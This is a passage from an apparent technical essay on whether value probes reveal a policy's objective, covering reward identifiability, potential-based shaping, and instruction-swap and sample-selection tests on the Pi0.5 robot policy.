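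Applying this formula to a probe does not by itself show what a policy values, because the formula returns a reward for any set of numbers. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 violate the Bellman equation for the true reward, but they imply rewards of −0.25, −0.31 and 0.9, and satisfy the equation for those rewards exactly. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves a one-to-one correspondence of this kind between rewards and action values for a fixed policy, using the version of the equation that includes a bonus for randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that any action-value function is therefore consistent with some reward by construction.

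Checking whether the probe's values are consistent with a reward is a test only if the researcher fixes the reward beforehand. If the researcher also used that reward to make the labels, recovering it from the probe only recovers what the probe was trained on. For example, an accurate probe on the corner-seeking maze agent would imply a reward at the cheese, because the labels were made with a reward there.

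State values also leave out how the reward depends on the action. Under the coin-toss policy, the implied reward in $s_3$ is 0.5. The reward could be 1 for going down and 0 for going up, as in Murphy's example, or 0.5 for both. Action values would distinguish these cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that action values determine the expected reward of every action in every state, though not how that reward is divided among the possible next states.

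Behaviour determines much less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a designer can add a difference of potentials to the reward without changing which policy is optimal. This is called *reward shaping*. For any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero once the episode has ended, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

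Over an attempt, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Every state value and action value therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages and the best actions stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows that the advantages don't change.

| State | Potential $\Phi$ | Best policy's value, original reward | Best policy's value, shaped reward |
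|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| $s_2$ | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $s_3$ | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The shaping reverses the order of the states by value, but going down is still best everywhere. Perfect probes for the original and shaped rewards would therefore rank the states in opposite orders, and we could not determine from the best policy's choices which probe describes its objective. A selector that compared only the shaped values of the next states would wrongly go up from $s_2$, towards the state with value 0.81. Adding the reward for the step corrects this, giving 0.60 for going down and 0.43 for going up.

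Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains in general. An optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. A policy that chooses actions with softmax probabilities narrows down the reward further, but rewards that differ only by potential shaping still produce the same policy.

They also prove that a recovered reward can fail badly when the dynamics change. If a move never led to a certain state during training, the data don't constrain the reward for reaching that state by that move. If new dynamics make that outcome possible, its recovered reward can be any number. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. It explains why even thorough observation of one environment may not predict choices in another, and why Brown and Young measure preferences in mazes that their agents have not seen.

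### Swapping the instruction

Pi0.5 receives a written instruction, so Zhang and colleagues could test whether the probe's score depends on the goal. They kept the camera image fixed, swapped the instruction for one from another task and compared the scores. If the score measured progress towards the instructed goal, an image of the gripper carrying a wine bottle to the rack should usually score higher with "put the bottle on the rack" than with an instruction to open a drawer.

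As a check, they repeated the swap with a probe on the vision encoder, which does not receive the instruction. The score did not change in any of 14,080 pairs. Scores from the language-conditioned activations changed, but not in a consistent direction. With one random seed, the probe on the final layer scored the original instruction 0.12 higher on average, and higher in 53.7% of pairs. With another seed, the original scored 0.08 lower. A probe on layer 8 scored it 0.02 lower, and higher in only 37.1% of pairs.

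The near-zero averages hide large differences between tasks. For the probe that averaged +0.12, these were:

| Task | Original score minus swapped score | Pairs in which the original scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Open top drawer | −1.40 | 9.2% |
| Open middle drawer | −1.07 | 16.5% |
| Push plate | −0.15 | 40.9% |
| Bowl on stove | +0.19 | 51.5% |
| Bowl on cabinet | +0.31 | 56.6% |
| Bowl on plate | +0.49 | 64.8% |
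| Turn on stove | +0.56 | 67.2% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | +0.92 | 81.3% |
| Wine on cabinet | +1.04 | 84.8% |
| Wine rack | +1.24 | 90.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction affects the probe's input, but that the score is not a calibrated reward. The sizes of the changes in score support this, because the labels run from 0 to 1 and an average change of more than 1 means that many scores lie outside that range. The recordings pair each attempt with its own instruction, so a mismatched pair is probably too unlike them for the probe to extrapolate sensibly.

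A simple explanation for the pattern is that each instruction adds a roughly constant amount to the score, whatever the image shows. If drawer instructions lower the score and wine instructions raise it, the original will look bad in drawer tasks and good in wine tasks, without the probe detecting any match between image and goal. Writing $q(i,g)$ for the score of image $i$ with instruction $g$, the combination

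$$q(A,A) + q(B,B) - q(A,B) - q(B,A)$$

cancels these constants and leaves only the effect of the match. Averaging over all swaps would do the same if every pair of tasks appeared equally often, and the three averages are close to zero. But the task means in the table average +0.21 instead of +0.12, so the tasks did not contribute equally and the constants may not have cancelled completely.

A constant of this kind cancels out when candidate actions are compared, but it counts against the reading that the policy chooses actions to raise this score, because the score often drops when the policy's own instruction replaces a wrong one.

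The test also lacks correct answers for the swapped pairs. In a failed attempt, the original instruction has a label of 0, so there is no reason to expect it to score higher than the swapped one. Restoring the simulator and running Pi0.5 under both instructions would show how often each leads to success from the same image, and the probe's scores could then be compared with the difference in success rates.

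### What an improvement from selection implies

Zhang and colleagues take their selection gains as a sign that Pi0.5 does not fully use the value-like signal when it generates actions. Their reasoning is partly sound. If a policy sampled only actions with the highest possible chance of success, all 16 candidates would be equally good and no selector could raise the success rate. So if selection does raise it, the policy was not already maximising success, whether the selector was the probe or the simulator's success check.

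The policy may still be aiming at success even if the selector improves on its choices. Pi0.5 generates a chunk without trying it out, while the selector observes what 16 chunks lead to. This extra search can improve the choices of a policy that already pursues success as well as its computation allows. Similarly, a chess program plays worse with one second per move than with a minute, though its objective is the same.

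Random sampling has a similar effect. The soft-optimal policy described earlier, which picks an action worth 0.9 over one worth 0.8 only 73% of the time, gets an average value of 0.873. Choosing the better action from its samples raises this to almost 0.9, even though the policy's probabilities depend only on value.

A policy may also contain information that its action head does not use. This may be true of Pi0.5, which seems to discard the output that the selector's probe reads. The selector's use of that information could explain a gain in performance even if the policy pursues no objective and has only learned to reproduce demonstrated movements.

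The same gain could appear in a policy with a different objective. Suppose the maze agent takes the branch to the corner 90% of the time and the branch to the cheese 10%. A selector with an accurate cheese probe and 16 samples to choose from raises success from 10% to 81.5%, the chance that at least one sample takes the cheese branch, but the agent still prefers the corner.

Reducing the randomness could help tell these cases apart. The soft-optimal policy would improve from 0.873 towards 0.9, while the maze agent would get worse, from 10% towards zero. Zhang and colleagues report a little data of this kind, from random choice at two sampling temperatures. When the temperature fell from 0.7 to 0.3, success rose from 25% to 65% on the middle drawer but fell from 55% to 15% on the top drawer. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the opposite results may be partly chance. A larger test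 would also have to record what the robot did when it failed, because errors from noise should scatter, while a different objective should repeatedly lead the arm to the same wrong place.
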